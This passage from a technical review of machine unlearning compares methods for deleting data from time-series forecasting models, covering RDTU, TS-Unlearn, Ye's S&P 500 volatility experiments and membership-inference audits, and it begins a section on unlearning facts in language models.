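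Bourtoule and colleagues give a formula for the expected number of examples in the retraining, with $N$ examples, $S$ shards and $K$ deletions handled together:

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)-K$$

With $N=8{,}641$, $S=10$ and $K=129$, the result is 8,512, the whole retain set. In their experiments, sharding saved time only with fewer than three deletions per shard, or fewer than 30 across ten shards. A single faulty hour affects 120 windows, which already exceeds this limit.

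The developer can limit how many shards are affected by giving each shard the windows from about five consecutive weeks. The 129 affected windows are neighbours, so they usually fall in one shard and at worst in two. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly suggest grouping data that people are likely to delete together. However, each model is then trained on only one part of the year. A model trained on January has no data on demand in July, so averaging the ten forecasts could give a worse result than using a single model trained on the whole year. Shi and colleagues did not test sharding.

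With data from many sensors, the developer could also assign each sensor's record to a single shard. But many traffic models link sensors in a graph so that each forecast can use information from other roads. Guo (2025), in *Spatio-Temporal Graph Unlearning*, points out that one sensor's data then spread through the whole graph and over time, and that deleting them can take nearly as much computation as full retraining. Guo divides the graph into local groups and then reconstructs the connections between them. *Spatial Entropy based Partitioning for Spatiotemporal Graph Unlearning* (2026) also divides the graph, training a separate encoder for each part and then a small layer that links the parts. A deletion requires retraining only the affected encoder and the linking layer.

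### The missing wrong label

In image classification, a random wrong label is clearly incorrect but is still one of the network's normal outputs. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* makes several copies of each selected example and gives them random wrong labels. A classifier can fit these conflicting labels by spreading its probability over many classes, which represents uncertainty.

A forecasting model of the usual kind outputs a single curve and has no way to be unsure. With squared error, the best single answer to many random targets is their average:

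$$\arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(c-y_{\text{rand}})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[y_{\text{rand}}]$$

If the random targets are centred on the series' average, the model learns to forecast that average for the forgotten windows, whatever the input. This flat line is still a definite forecast, and usually a poor one. Using a real curve from a retained window as the target does not solve the problem either, because the curve may start far from the last input value, show a rush hour in the middle of the night, or happen to be close to the right answer.

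*Deep Regression Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2023) adapts random labelling to numerical outputs by drawing the wrong labels from a bell curve fitted to real ones. It also proposes a "blindspot" method, which briefly trains a new network on the retain set, then trains the original model to match that network on the forget set. This resembles bad teaching, except that the teacher has had some training on the task.

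Their experiments suggest that the problem depends partly on what the developer deletes. In one, they removed everyone aged 0 to 30 from a network that estimates age from photographs. The average error on these faces was 8.1 for the original network and 15.1 for the one retrained without them. Random labels raised the original network's error to 13.7. They worked fairly well because the retrained network was also inaccurate on these faces. Deleting a few days from a long record is different because a retrained model can usually still forecast those days from similar ones.

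Tarun and colleagues also tested one-step forecasts of electricity demand, deleting unusually low values instead of a period. The original model's loss on the deleted data was 0.87, close to the retrained model's 0.90. Random labels raised the loss to 1.40 and blindspot raised it to 1.25, so by this measure both methods did worse than no unlearning. But when the overall distributions of forecasts were compared, the original model was much further from the retrained model than either unlearned model was. Each figure comes from a single run, which makes it hard to tell which measure to trust.

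### Targets made from noise

In 2026, Ziyi Wang and colleagues designed TS-Unlearn specifically for forecasting. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the developer feeds random noise into the original model and uses the resulting forecasts as targets for the windows to be forgotten. The model has learned what the series normally looks like, so its forecasts should stay within a plausible range even when the input is noise. TS-Unlearn also adjusts the balance between forgetting and retaining throughout training. Ye instead describes the target as the noise itself. Ye also found that the method did badly on share data.

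These targets do not depend on the forgotten window, which is their weakness. A retrained model would forecast heavy traffic for a deleted Monday morning and light traffic for a deleted Sunday night, but both windows get targets from the same source.

### Estimating what a retrained model would forecast

The ideal target for a forgotten window is the forecast a retrained model would make for it. Shi and colleagues designed their method, RDTU, to estimate this forecast without retraining.

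**Kernel prediction.** RDTU starts with a formula that approximates a trained network. Take a network with random weights $\theta_0$. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two windows are to this network:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x')$$

It is large when the same small weight changes would alter both forecasts, which is also when gradient ascent on one window affects the other. The prediction for a window $x$ is then

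$$g(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + k(x)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,(y - f_{\theta_0})$$

where $K$ contains the similarities among the retained windows, $k(x)$ the similarities between $x$ and those windows, and $y$ their true targets. $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and the final $f_{\theta_0}$ stands for the random network's forecasts on the retained windows. The formula starts with the random network's forecast for $x$ and corrects it using the errors on retained windows, weighted by similarity. For an extremely wide network, this is close to what ordinary training would produce. RDTU averages the result over several random networks.

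**Replaceability score.** Some forgotten windows have close counterparts in the retained data and others do not. An ordinary weekday morning has many, but the morning of a major accident may have none. RDTU scores each forgotten window in two ways and averages the standardized results. One part measures how much the window would add to the range of patterns in the retained data:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\phi^{\top}G^{-1}\phi\right)$$

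Here $\phi$ is the window's standardized input, and $G$ summarises the directions in which the retained inputs vary. The other part of the score is the typical distance to the most similar retained inputs. A high total score means the window is hard to replace. Windows at the edge of the deleted interval should usually get low scores, because the retained data include nearly identical windows one step away.

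**Diffusion correction.** Real networks are not extremely wide, so their forecasts differ from the kernel prediction. For the original model, the developer can calculate this difference on every training window. RDTU trains a small diffusion model that takes the window, the kernel prediction and the score as inputs and generates the difference. To handle a deletion, RDTU recalculates the kernel prediction and the score from the retained data alone, generates several corrections and adds their average to the new prediction. This assumes that removing a small part of the data hardly changes how the network differs from the kernel prediction.

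In the final update, the original model trains on the forgotten windows with these estimated forecasts as labels, and on the retained windows with their true values. This is the common two-part objective with better labels for the forget set.

Two of Shi and colleagues' reasons for this design are doubtful. They say the score avoids the overhead of feeding raw windows to the diffusion model, but their formulas still include the window as an input. They also prefer diffusion to a simpler network because it can represent a range of possible corrections, but RDTU averages that range into a single value.

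### Results on four datasets

Shi and colleagues tested unlearning on hourly air pollution in Beijing, hourly road traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, brain recordings (EEG) from people doing mental arithmetic, and movement recordings from older adults (HAR70+). They chose ten sensors, sites or people from each dataset, trained a separate transformer for each one, and made three deletion requests per model. Each model used the past 16 to 32 values to forecast one step ahead. An air-quality window has 24 input values and one target, so a retained window can share 24 of its 25 values with a forgotten one.

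The main measure is the distance between the forecasts of the unlearned and retrained models on forgotten windows, as a percentage of the training series' standard deviation. At 100 per cent, the two typically differ by a full standard deviation. SSD, a method not discussed so far, shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the rest of the data. The distances, in per cent, were:

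| Model | Air quality | Traffic | EEG | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 6.6 | 15.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 |
| SSD | 52.9 | 72.7 | 54.1 | 72.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 162.1 | 140.9 | 102.2 | 288.1 |
| Zero as the label | 54.0 | 51.9 | 60.1 | 58.6 |
| Random labelling | 54.2 | 52.5 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| SCRUB | 8.5 | 12.0 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| TS-Unlearn | 7.6 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| RDTU | 4.6 | 9.9 | 3.8 | 9.8 |

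RDTU came closest to the retrained model on all four datasets. Random labelling and zero labels gave almost the same results on three of them, which would be expected if random targets teach the model to forecast their average. TS-Unlearn did much better than random labelling, even though its targets are also unrelated to the window. This may be because it has an adjustable balance between forgetting and retaining, but no experiment tests the two parts separately.

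NegGrad+ did worst everywhere. But it had the best accuracy scores of three methods when Zhao and colleagues tested vision transformers on CIFAR-100, so using a transformer cannot alone explain the failure. The overlapping windows, the squared error and the settings are all possible causes, and this experiment cannot separate their effects.

The original model was closer to the retrained model than the unlearned model was in 21 of the 28 comparisons. On the air quality and EEG data, only RDTU produced a model closer to the retrained one than the original was. The retrained model had evidently learned to make forecasts similar to the original's from the remaining data, so most methods changed the model far more than the deletion required.

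Compared with the unchanged model, RDTU reduced the distance by 18 to 36 per cent. Some of the remaining distance may be impossible to remove, because two models retrained on the same data would also differ by chance. The published tables do not show the size of this chance difference, so it is unclear whether an improvement from 6.6 to 4.6 per cent is large or small.

### Why the membership test favours a ruined model

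The second table gives each model's test error, then its score in a membership inference attack. The error is again relative to the standard deviation of the training series, so always forecasting the average would score about 1. An attack score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Air quality | Traffic | EEG | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 0.25 / 0.601 | 0.39 / 0.645 | 0.11 / 0.639 | 0.35 / 0.691 |
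| Retrained | 0.26 / 0.503 | 0.40 / 0.529 | 0.11 / 0.524 | 0.35 / 0.521 |
| SSD | 0.67 / 0.522 | 0.89 / 0.537 | 0.59 / 0.518 | 0.58 / 0.520 |
| NegGrad+ | 1.59 / 0.509 | 1.40 / 0.541 | 0.91 / 0.526 | 1.61 / 0.537 |
| Zero as the label | 0.60 / 0.509 | 0.69 / 0.539 | 0.59 / 0.518 | 0.42 / 0.523 |
| Random labelling | 0.61 / 0.507 | 0.71 / 0.537 | 0.58 / 0.518 | 0.54 / 0.522 |
| SCRUB | 0.27 / 0.520 | 0.41 / 0.550 | 0.21 / 0.537 | 0.36 / 0.550 |
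| TS-Unlearn | 0.27 / 0.520 | 0.42 / 0.546 | 0.14 / 0.525 | 0.35 / 0.539 |
| RDTU | 0.26 / 0.500 | 0.39 / 0.542 | 0.11 / 0.524 | 0.34 / 0.518 |

NegGrad+ ruined the air quality model, whose test error of 1.59 is much higher than the error from always forecasting the average. Its attack score was still 0.509, which is close to chance and better than the scores of SCRUB and TS-Unlearn. A ruined model can pass this attack because it does badly on deleted and unseen intervals alike. The same is true of the population attacks on images, even though the attack used here is a stronger, per-example one.

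The attack scored 0.601 against the original model on air quality and 0.691 on the movement data, so the original models retained detectable traces of the deleted intervals even where their forecasts differed little from the retrained model's. Leaving the model unchanged may be acceptable if the aim is accurate forecasts, but not if it is privacy. RDTU came within 0.004 of the retrained model's attack score on three datasets and within 0.013 on traffic.

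### Which parts of RDTU matter

Shi and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and measured the distance to the retrained model again, in per cent:

| Version | Air quality | Traffic | EEG | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel prediction alone | 5.2 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| Simple network instead of diffusion | 5.1 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| Diffusion without the score | 5.1 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
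| Full RDTU | 4.6 | 9.9 | 3.8 | 9.8 |

The kernel prediction accounts for most of the benefit. Without any correction, it beat the unchanged model and every older method on all four datasets. Diffusion and the score improved results slightly on three datasets and hardly at all on the movement data. The main lesson may be that labels estimated from the retained data work much better than arbitrary ones.

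Shi and colleagues also gave RDTU an advantage by tuning its balance between forgetting and retaining separately for each dataset, mainly using the distance to the retrained model and the test error. The best ratio ranged from 0.2 on EEG to 1.8 on air quality. A developer who needs unlearning because retraining is too expensive could not tune it this way, since they would have no retrained model to compare against. Shi and colleagues describe no comparable search for the older methods, some of which might have done better with other settings.

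### Longer forecasts and other limits

Shi and colleagues repeated the experiments with forecasts of three and six steps. The table shows the distance to the retrained model for one, three and six steps, in per cent:

| Model | Air quality | Traffic | EEG | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 6.6 / 10.9 / 12.4 | 15.6 / 15.6 / 17.0 | 5.2 / 5.2 / 10.7 | 12.0 / 12.5 / 13.9 |
| SCRUB | 8.5 / 10.2 / 46.4 | 12.0 / 14.9 / 51.4 | 19.0 / 8.5 / 13.5 | 11.7 / 12.2 / 13.5 |
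| TS-Unlearn | 7.6 / 10.7 / 11.7 | 13.5 / 17.6 / 30.9 | 8.6 / 8.3 / 14.6 | 12.8 / 12.8 / 14.6 |
| RDTU | 4.6 / 8.0 / 10.0 | 9.9 / 14.8 / 16.1 | 3.8 / 6.7 / 11.0 | 9.8 / 10.6 / 11.3 |

On traffic, RDTU's advantage over the unchanged model shrank from 5.6 points at one step to 0.9 at six. On EEG, the unchanged model was closer than RDTU at three and six steps. The three-step comparison may be unreliable, because the unchanged model's distances on traffic and EEG are identical to two decimal places for one and three steps, which suggests a copying error.

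SCRUB's results changed even more. On air quality, its distance rose from 10.2 to 46.4 per cent when the forecast grew from three steps to six, with the same data and type of network. A small change in the task can therefore turn a reasonable result into a bad one within a single modality.

The experiments are also small. Retraining for one-step forecasts took between 9 and 32 seconds, and RDTU was only 2.2 to 5.6 times faster. On EEG with six-step forecasts, RDTU took 13 seconds, longer than the 9 seconds for retraining with three-step forecasts. A developer with models of this size could retrain them instead. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that RDTU may need more computation for longer series, more variables and larger networks, since it computes gradients for many windows and repeats denoising for each forgotten window.

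The experiments tested only one type of network, so it is unknown how well any of these methods would work on recurrent or convolutional forecasting models. Each sensor or person also had a separate model, so the experiments do not show what happens when one person asks to have their data removed from a model trained on many people's data.

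## Deleting a year of US stock data and checking against retrained models

Small forecasting models are so quick to retrain that developers hardly need approximate unlearning for them, but this also makes them good test cases. In 2026, Ye compared 3,200 pairs of original and retrained models that forecast how much the share prices of large US companies in the S&P 500 index will vary. Investment firms may need to remove market data from trained models because they license the data from vendors and may have to stop using it when a licence ends.

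### The 3,200 pairs

Each model reads 64 trading days of one company's history, described by eleven features calculated from its returns (daily percentage changes in price), and forecasts the company's volatility, the standard deviation of its returns, over the next five days. Ye standardized the targets across companies each day, so a model only has to learn which shares will be more volatile than others. Test skill is the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes, calculated for each day and averaged over the test year. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one about 0. The data cover about 480 companies a day from 2015 to 2025, excluding companies that have since left the index.

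Ye trained each model on five consecutive years, validated it on the next year and tested it on the year after that. Each such split is a fold. The first fold trains on 2016–2020 and tests on 2022, and the last trains on 2019–2023 and tests on 2025. In each fold, Ye deleted each of the five training years in turn. The two models in a pair have the same settings and random seed, so they differ only in their training data. Five networks, four folds, five deleted years and three levels of deletion make 300 combinations. As a control, Ye deleted randomly chosen windows instead of a year in another 20 combinations. With ten seeds for each combination, there are 3,200 pairs.

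The five networks have quite different inductive biases. The ordinary Transformer uses attention, with weights that depend on the input. *TSMixer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses simple layers that alternately mix days and features, and each day's position in the window has a fixed weight. *SegRNN* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is a recurrent network that reads short segments in order and updates a summary after each one. PatchTST (*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, 2022) also cuts the history into segments but processes each variable separately. iTransformer treats each variable's whole history as a single token and applies attention across variables instead of time, according to the review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026).

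Ye also fitted HAR, a standard formula with only four parameters that predicts volatility from its average over the past day, week and month.

| Model | Test skill, lowest to highest of four folds |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.454–0.570 |
| TSMixer | 0.458–0.560 |
| SegRNN | 0.441–0.517 |
| HAR | 0.384–0.508 |
| iTransformer | 0.125–0.221 |
| PatchTST | 0.168–0.181 |

The first three networks beat HAR in every fold, and the last two never did. There is little reason to use a large network that forecasts worse than a four-parameter formula, so the main comparisons of unlearning methods cover only the first three.

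iTransformer may score poorly because it rescales each variable's history before processing it. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) points out that this removes the history's mean and standard deviation, and a volatility model needs the standard deviation. SegRNN only subtracts the last value, which leaves the spread unchanged. Ye did not test this explanation, but a wider search over settings did not bring either weak network above HAR.

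### Four ways to delete one trading day

A request to delete 2020 is ambiguous, because a single day can affect a model in several ways. On 16 March 2020, for example, the S&P 500 fell by 12 per cent. Ye distinguishes four levels of deletion, each of which includes the ones before it:

- **Targets.** The return on 16 March helps to determine the five-day volatility that the model had to forecast on each of the five previous trading days. This level deletes those five windows for each company.
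- **Windows.** The same return is part of the input on 16 March and the next 63 trading days. This level deletes those 64 windows too, and recalculates the averages and spreads used to scale the inputs.
- **Derived data.** A 20-day average calculated on 1 April still depends on 16 March. A window that starts on 1 April and uses this average must therefore go as well, although it doesn't contain 16 March itself.
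- **Whole pipeline.** If the developer used data from 2020 to choose the size of the network, that choice also has to be made again.

The first two levels together delete 69 windows per company for this one day, which matches the earlier formula for overlapping windows. Shi and colleagues use the second level in their experiments, and Ye uses it by default. The fourth level needed no separate experiment because Ye chose all the settings using pre-2016 data.

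For a whole year the overlap matters less. With 253 trading days in 2020, the first level removes windows from 257 forecast dates. The second adds 64 more, an increase of 25 per cent, provided that the training data continue into 2021. Ye reports the same percentage. The table shows how the level affects the forget set and the memorization gap for the Transformer, averaged over the four folds:

| Level | Size of the forget set for 2020 | Memorization gap |
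|---|---|---|
| Targets | 20% of all training windows | 0.527 |
| Windows | 25% more than for targets | 0.375 |
| Derived data | 2% more than for windows | 0.368 |

Ye measures the memorization gap in average squared error on the forget set $F$:

$$G_F = \mathcal{L}_F(\text{retrained}) - \mathcal{L}_F(\text{original})$$

In an invented example, the original model has an error of 0.5 on the deleted data and the retrained model has an error of 0.9, so the gap is 0.4.

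The gap for 2020 became smaller at each stricter level for all five networks in all four folds. This is partly an effect of averaging, because the second level adds windows from early 2021 whose targets are ordinary days. These increase the number of windows by 25 per cent, so if their gap were zero, the average would fall from 0.527 to about 0.42. The new scaling and the different retrained model may account for the rest. Two firms that delete the same year at different levels could report quite different amounts of memorization, so a data licence should specify the level.

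### What the networks memorized

The memorization gap depended strongly on how turbulent the deleted year was. Annualized volatility was 38 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic caused a crash, 24 per cent in the falling market of 2022, and between 7 and 16 per cent in the other six years. For every network, the gap was largest for 2020, near zero for the calm years and in between for 2022. Deleting the same number of random windows also produced a gap near zero, so the amount of deleted data cannot explain the pattern.

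Ye suggests that the other years contain few substitutes for 2020, while calm years resemble one another. The experiment does not establish that this is the reason, but it would fit the results on images, where models memorize unusual photographs most. There is almost nothing to unlearn for a calm year, much as with the spoken keywords described earlier.

Deleting 2020 also improved test skill for all three usable networks in every fold and at every level, with the largest gains in the 2022 test year. HAR became slightly worse without 2020, so the data did not harm every model. Removing a recent calm year generally reduced skill. Matching the original model's test score therefore doesn't show that an unlearned model behaves as it should, since the retrained model may score higher or lower.

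### A retrained model can still forecast 2020

The Transformer in the 2024 fold gives the clearest evidence about the right target for forgetting. The original model ranked companies by their volatility in 2020 with a correlation of 0.55. A model retrained without the 2020 data still reached 0.51. It had learned from other years which kinds of shares tend to be volatile, and most of this knowledge also applied to the 2020 crash.

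The small difference in correlation seems to conflict with the Transformer's large memorization gap. On targets with a variance of 1, an optimally scaled forecast has a squared error of $1-r^2$, where $r$ is its correlation with the targets. If rank correlation behaves roughly like ordinary correlation, a fall from 0.55 to 0.51 should raise the error by only about 0.04, but the average gap at the same level of deletion was 0.375.

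Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the size of the forecasts rather than their order. A network that has never trained on a crash might forecast too high a value for every company on the worst days, which would increase the squared error but leave the ranking unchanged. The results for TSMixer are consistent with this explanation, since its error on 2020 after retraining was above 1, which is worse than forecasting the average for every company. A firm that uses only the ranking might hardly notice the loss in accuracy.

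Ye then applied TS-Unlearn, the forecasting method that uses noise to make its targets, at increasingly aggressive settings. Correlation on 2020 fell towards zero, far below the retrained model's 0.51, while test skill fell 14 per cent, from 0.49 to 0.42. Results also varied about ten times as much between seeds. Exact deletion changed test skill by at most about 3 per cent in this fold, so TS-Unlearn did damage that retraining would not.

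Ye reimplemented TS-Unlearn and describes its targets differently from Shi and colleagues, so this is stronger evidence against using noise as a target than against the published method.

### Closure: how far a method moves towards the retrained model

To compare methods, Ye measures closure, the share of the memorization gap that a method closes. For an unlearned model $m$,

$$\kappa(m) = \frac{\mathcal{L}_F(m) - \mathcal{L}_F(\text{original})}{G_F}$$

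In the invented example above, the original model's error is 0.5 and the retrained model's is 0.9. A closure of 1 means the error after unlearning matches the retrained model's. A method that raises the error to 0.8 has a closure of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. One that raises it to 1.1 has a closure of 1.5, because the error is now higher than the retrained model's.

Closure is meaningless when the gap is tiny. If the two errors were 0.70 and 0.71, a method that raised the error to 0.75 would have a closure of 5, even though it barely changed the model. For this reason, Ye reports closure only for 2020, so the comparison of methods depends on a single unusual year.

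A closure of 1 also means only that two average errors match. An unlearned model could reach it by making all its forecasts too large, even if the retrained model's errors were on quite different days. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the distance between the two models' forecasts.

### One loss, three networks

Plain gradient ascent diverged in every test, so Ye compared four other methods: fine-tuning on the retain set, SCRUB, TS-Unlearn and a "hinge" method that minimises

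$$\mathcal{L}_R + \alpha \max\{0,\; \tau - \mathcal{L}_F\}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_R$ and $\mathcal{L}_F$ are the squared errors on the retain and forget sets. The settings were $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$. While the error on the forget set is below 1, the hinge works like NegGrad+. Once the error passes 1, the second term becomes zero and only ordinary training continues. This prevents the runaway growth that squared error causes in gradient ascent.

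Four methods on three usable networks make twelve pairs. Only the hinge on TSMixer stayed near the retrained model in all four folds. The hinge was also the best method on the other two networks, but with different errors:

| Network | Closure, lowest to highest of four folds | Largest shortfall in test skill | Time relative to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegRNN | 0.44–0.79 | 0.004 | 0.2 |
| TSMixer | 0.74–1.18 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
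| Transformer | 1.12–1.36 | 0.011 | 0.4 |

Compared with the retrained model, the same loss made SegRNN forget too little, TSMixer about the right amount and the Transformer too much. It overshot about fivefold on iTransformer, but that network's small memorization gap magnifies any error in closure.

Fine-tuning and SCRUB mostly failed because they changed the model too little. SCRUB's results on PatchTST also varied by a factor of about a hundred between seeds. With its planned settings, TS-Unlearn closed at most a fifth of the gap on any network, yet in the 2022 fold its test skill was 0.07 to 0.13 below the retrained model's.

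Calling the best pair "near" is generous, because in one fold the hinge closed only three quarters of the gap on TSMixer. TSMixer's range also overlaps slightly with those of the other two networks. But the ranges for SegRNN and the Transformer lie entirely on opposite sides of 1, which is good evidence that the network matters.

The results also depend on the training years. For some pairs, closure was below 1 in one fold and above 1 in another, even though the gaps varied much less in size and neighbouring folds share four of their five training years. No fold was consistently the hardest.

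### How strong is the evidence on inductive bias?

This is the clearest evidence so far that a network's inductive bias affects unlearning. In most of the other comparisons, the data or the task changed along with the network. Zhao and colleagues compared vision transformers on the same photographs, but the models had all been pretrained, and not all in the same way. Ye trained every network from scratch on the same stock data for the same task, so neither pretraining nor modality can explain the differences.

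But the hinge's success on TSMixer is partly a coincidence. The method aims for an error of 1 whatever the retrained model would do, and on TSMixer the retrained model's error happens to be only a little higher. Suppose the hinge brought three networks from an error of 0.6 to exactly 1.0. With invented errors for the retrained models, closure would be:

| Retrained model's error | Memorization gap | Closure |
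|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.33 |

This resembles the pattern for SegRNN, TSMixer and the Transformer, even though the hinge had the same effect on all three. The networks may therefore differ more in what they can infer about 2020 from other years than in how they respond to unlearning. That would still be an effect of inductive bias, but it would not mean that a recurrent network's memories are harder to remove than a transformer's. Ye notes that the same threshold would overshoot on calm years, when the retrained model's error is below 1.

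The study does not identify which property of the networks is responsible for the pattern. Chen and colleagues emphasise that TSMixer's weights for each time step are fixed, while those in recurrent and attention networks depend on the input. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because SegRNN and the Transformer both have input-dependent weights but had opposite errors. Another possible cause is how a network combines variables. In Lin and colleagues' original design, SegRNN reads each variable separately, whereas TSMixer mixes them. With only three networks, though, many properties will fit the results by chance.

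The networks that forecast better on test data also memorized more, so Ye cannot separate the effects of forecasting skill and memorization. On images, Zhao and colleagues suggested that methods based on gradient ascent suit the Swin transformer because it memorizes more than ViT, with an average memorization score on CIFAR-10 of 0.17 against 0.09. On stock data, Ye found that the memorization gap did not predict which method would work best on a network.

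Tuning may also be a cause, because Ye fixed the unlearning methods' settings in advance and they may have suited TSMixer better. A more conclusive experiment would change one component, for example by replacing attention with fixed weights, while keeping the network's size and test performance about the same.

A developer can't tell whether closure is near 1 without retraining a model. Ye concludes that each network and training period needs its own check against a retrained model. Retraining took only 3 to 18 minutes on one graphics processor. Running the hinge and then checking it would take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as retraining alone, and by then the developer would already have the retrained model.

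### Auditing when examples depend on one another

A vendor may want proof that a firm's model no longer contains its data. Ye studied whether such an audit could work, using ten original and ten retrained models for each combination of network, fold and deleted year. The measure is the difference between their average errors on the deleted year, divided by the typical spread between seeds:

$$d' = \frac{\overline{\mathcal{L}_F(\text{retrained})} - \overline{\mathcal{L}_F(\text{original})}}{\text{sd}_{\text{pool}}}$$

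A high $d'$ means that an auditor can easily tell the two groups apart. Across the 100 combinations, $d'$ ranged from −0.4 to 14.0 and was below 2 in 17 per cent of them. The low values came from years that the models had hardly memorized.

Suppose the licence for data from 2017, a very calm year, has expired. If models trained with and without that year make almost the same errors, the auditor will find no trace of it whether or not the firm deleted it. A null result does not prove deletion, because the model may have memorized little from that year. The auditor should first check that the test can distinguish models known to have trained on the year from models known not to have.

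Testing one window at a time works much worse. For each deleted window, Ye checked whether the original model had a lower error than the retrained model. It did just over half the time in a typical combination and 69 per cent of the time in the most favourable one, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* when they attacked models that forecast brain recordings. Against N-HiTS, a network of fully connected layers, one attack identified 7.4 per cent of the training windows while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the others. When the attack combined all of a person's windows, it identified every person in the training data with no false alarms. The combined attack identified only 31 per cent of the people when used against a recurrent network trained on the same recordings. The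 choice of network therefore affects how much a forecasting model leaks, although N-HiTS was also the better forecaster, so leakage again rose with forecasting skill.

Johansson and colleagues multiply the scores of a person's 14,881 windows as if they were independent, although neighbouring windows overlap almost completely. The product can therefore overstate the evidence. It can still rank people correctly, but it is not a true probability.

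The share data have a second kind of dependence. On any day, about 480 companies react to the same market news, and neighbouring days have overlapping inputs and targets. Ye averaged the errors within each day and used standard errors that allow for correlation between days. Treating every window as independent instead inflated the t-statistic, which measures the size of a difference relative to noise, by a median factor of 1.9. Correcting for that factor would reduce a t-statistic of 3.0 to about 1.6, which most researchers would not count as significant. Because the t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of independent observations, the mistake is like claiming 3.6 times as much data.

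If the companies' stocks were perfectly correlated, the factor would be about 22, the square root of 480. It may be much smaller because standardizing the targets each day removes market-wide changes.

Dependence can also distort the results of an attack that compares deleted examples with unseen ones. In *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) used a clustering algorithm to divide data into training examples and outsiders, so that the two groups differed systematically. Standard attacks could then separate them perfectly, even when the model had been trained with differential privacy. Ye avoids this problem by testing both sets of models on the same deleted days.

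Testing the same models on more windows does not make up for having few models, because each model's random seed affects its error on every window. To measure more precisely how models trained with and without the deleted year differ, an auditor has to train more of both with new seeds.

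## Language models: facts that other text still supports

A model retrained without the share prices of 2020 could still forecast that year fairly well, because other years resembled it. Text offers even closer substitutes, since other documents may state the same fact outright, and this makes a deletion request ambiguous. Suppose 100 web pages give a politician's birthplace and the owner of one page asks a developer to remove that page from the training data. Retraining the model on the other 99 pages would meet the request, even though the model would still output the birthplace. It would do almost nothing for a politician who wanted the model to stop outputting the birthplace.

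Image researchers mostly designed their methods for requests like the page owner's, where the forget set is a list of known examples and a model retrained without them shows what should remain. Even in class unlearning, which looks more like removing knowledge, the class label identifies every example of the class, whereas no label marks every document that supports a fact.

The two kinds of request are the same when a fact appears nowhere outside the forget set. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, meets this condition by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a language model on all the authors, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. The spoken questions about invented people, described earlier, work the same way.

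### What a model retrained without a passage still knows

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of other text by retraining language models from scratch. The researchers gave a trained model the first 25 tokens of each training document and collected the 50-token sequences where it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted these sequences wherever they occurred in the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them. When the researchers also deleted passages that matched only in part, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

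The model could complete the remaining sequences because some had near-copies elsewhere or survived in shorter fragments, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. A test that treats every exact completion as a failure to forget would therefore fail a model that had never trained on the passage. But the 40 per cent figure may not apply to private text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on another model, reports that many of the memorized passages were software licences and other boilerplate. A letter that appears only once would probably have much less of its text repeated elsewhere.

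*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that after language models unlearned a single example, they still answered questions from similar examples in wording close to the correct answers. The models had also trained on those similar examples, so a model retrained without the single example would have learned from them too. Unlearning therefore failed to remove the knowledge, but it may still have deleted the example.

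A method that uses only the deleted page has no information about whether 99 other pages give the same fact or none do, so it cannot determine what a retrained model would answer. For a theoretical version of this problem, *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves a lower bound on the difficulty of unlearning, which rises as the retrained model depends more on the retained data and as the standard for matching that model becomes stricter. In forecasting, Shi and colleagues estimated the retrained model's answers from the retained windows, but a language model's training data can contain trillions of tokens.

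### Words that carry no fact

Text also has dependence inside each document, because a language model predicts every token from the ones before it. The log-probability of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, given a question $x$, is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability and $y_{<t}$ the earlier tokens of the answer. Gradient ascent lowers the whole sum. If the answer is "She comes from Lagos and lives in Madrid", the model should forget only the two cities, but gradient ascent also makes it less likely to write "comes from" after "She" or "in" after "lives", patterns it needs for other text.

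*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes this as a problem of signal and noise. The gradient for a passage is the sum of the gradients for its tokens. A few tokens push the model towards forgetting, and the rest mostly add noise. Giving more weight to the useful tokens should therefore do less damage for the same amount of forgetting.

Researchers have tried several ways to find those tokens. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) compares the predictions of two auxiliary models, selects the tokens on which they differ by more than a threshold, and applies gradient ascent to the five-token stretches around them. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) use the model's uncertainty in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*. They found that informative tokens tend to have more uncertain predictions than structural ones. For example, many cities could follow "comes from", so the model's prediction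 there is spread out, while "from" is easy to predict after "comes". A perfectly memorized fact could be an exception, since the model would predict the city with little uncertainty too.

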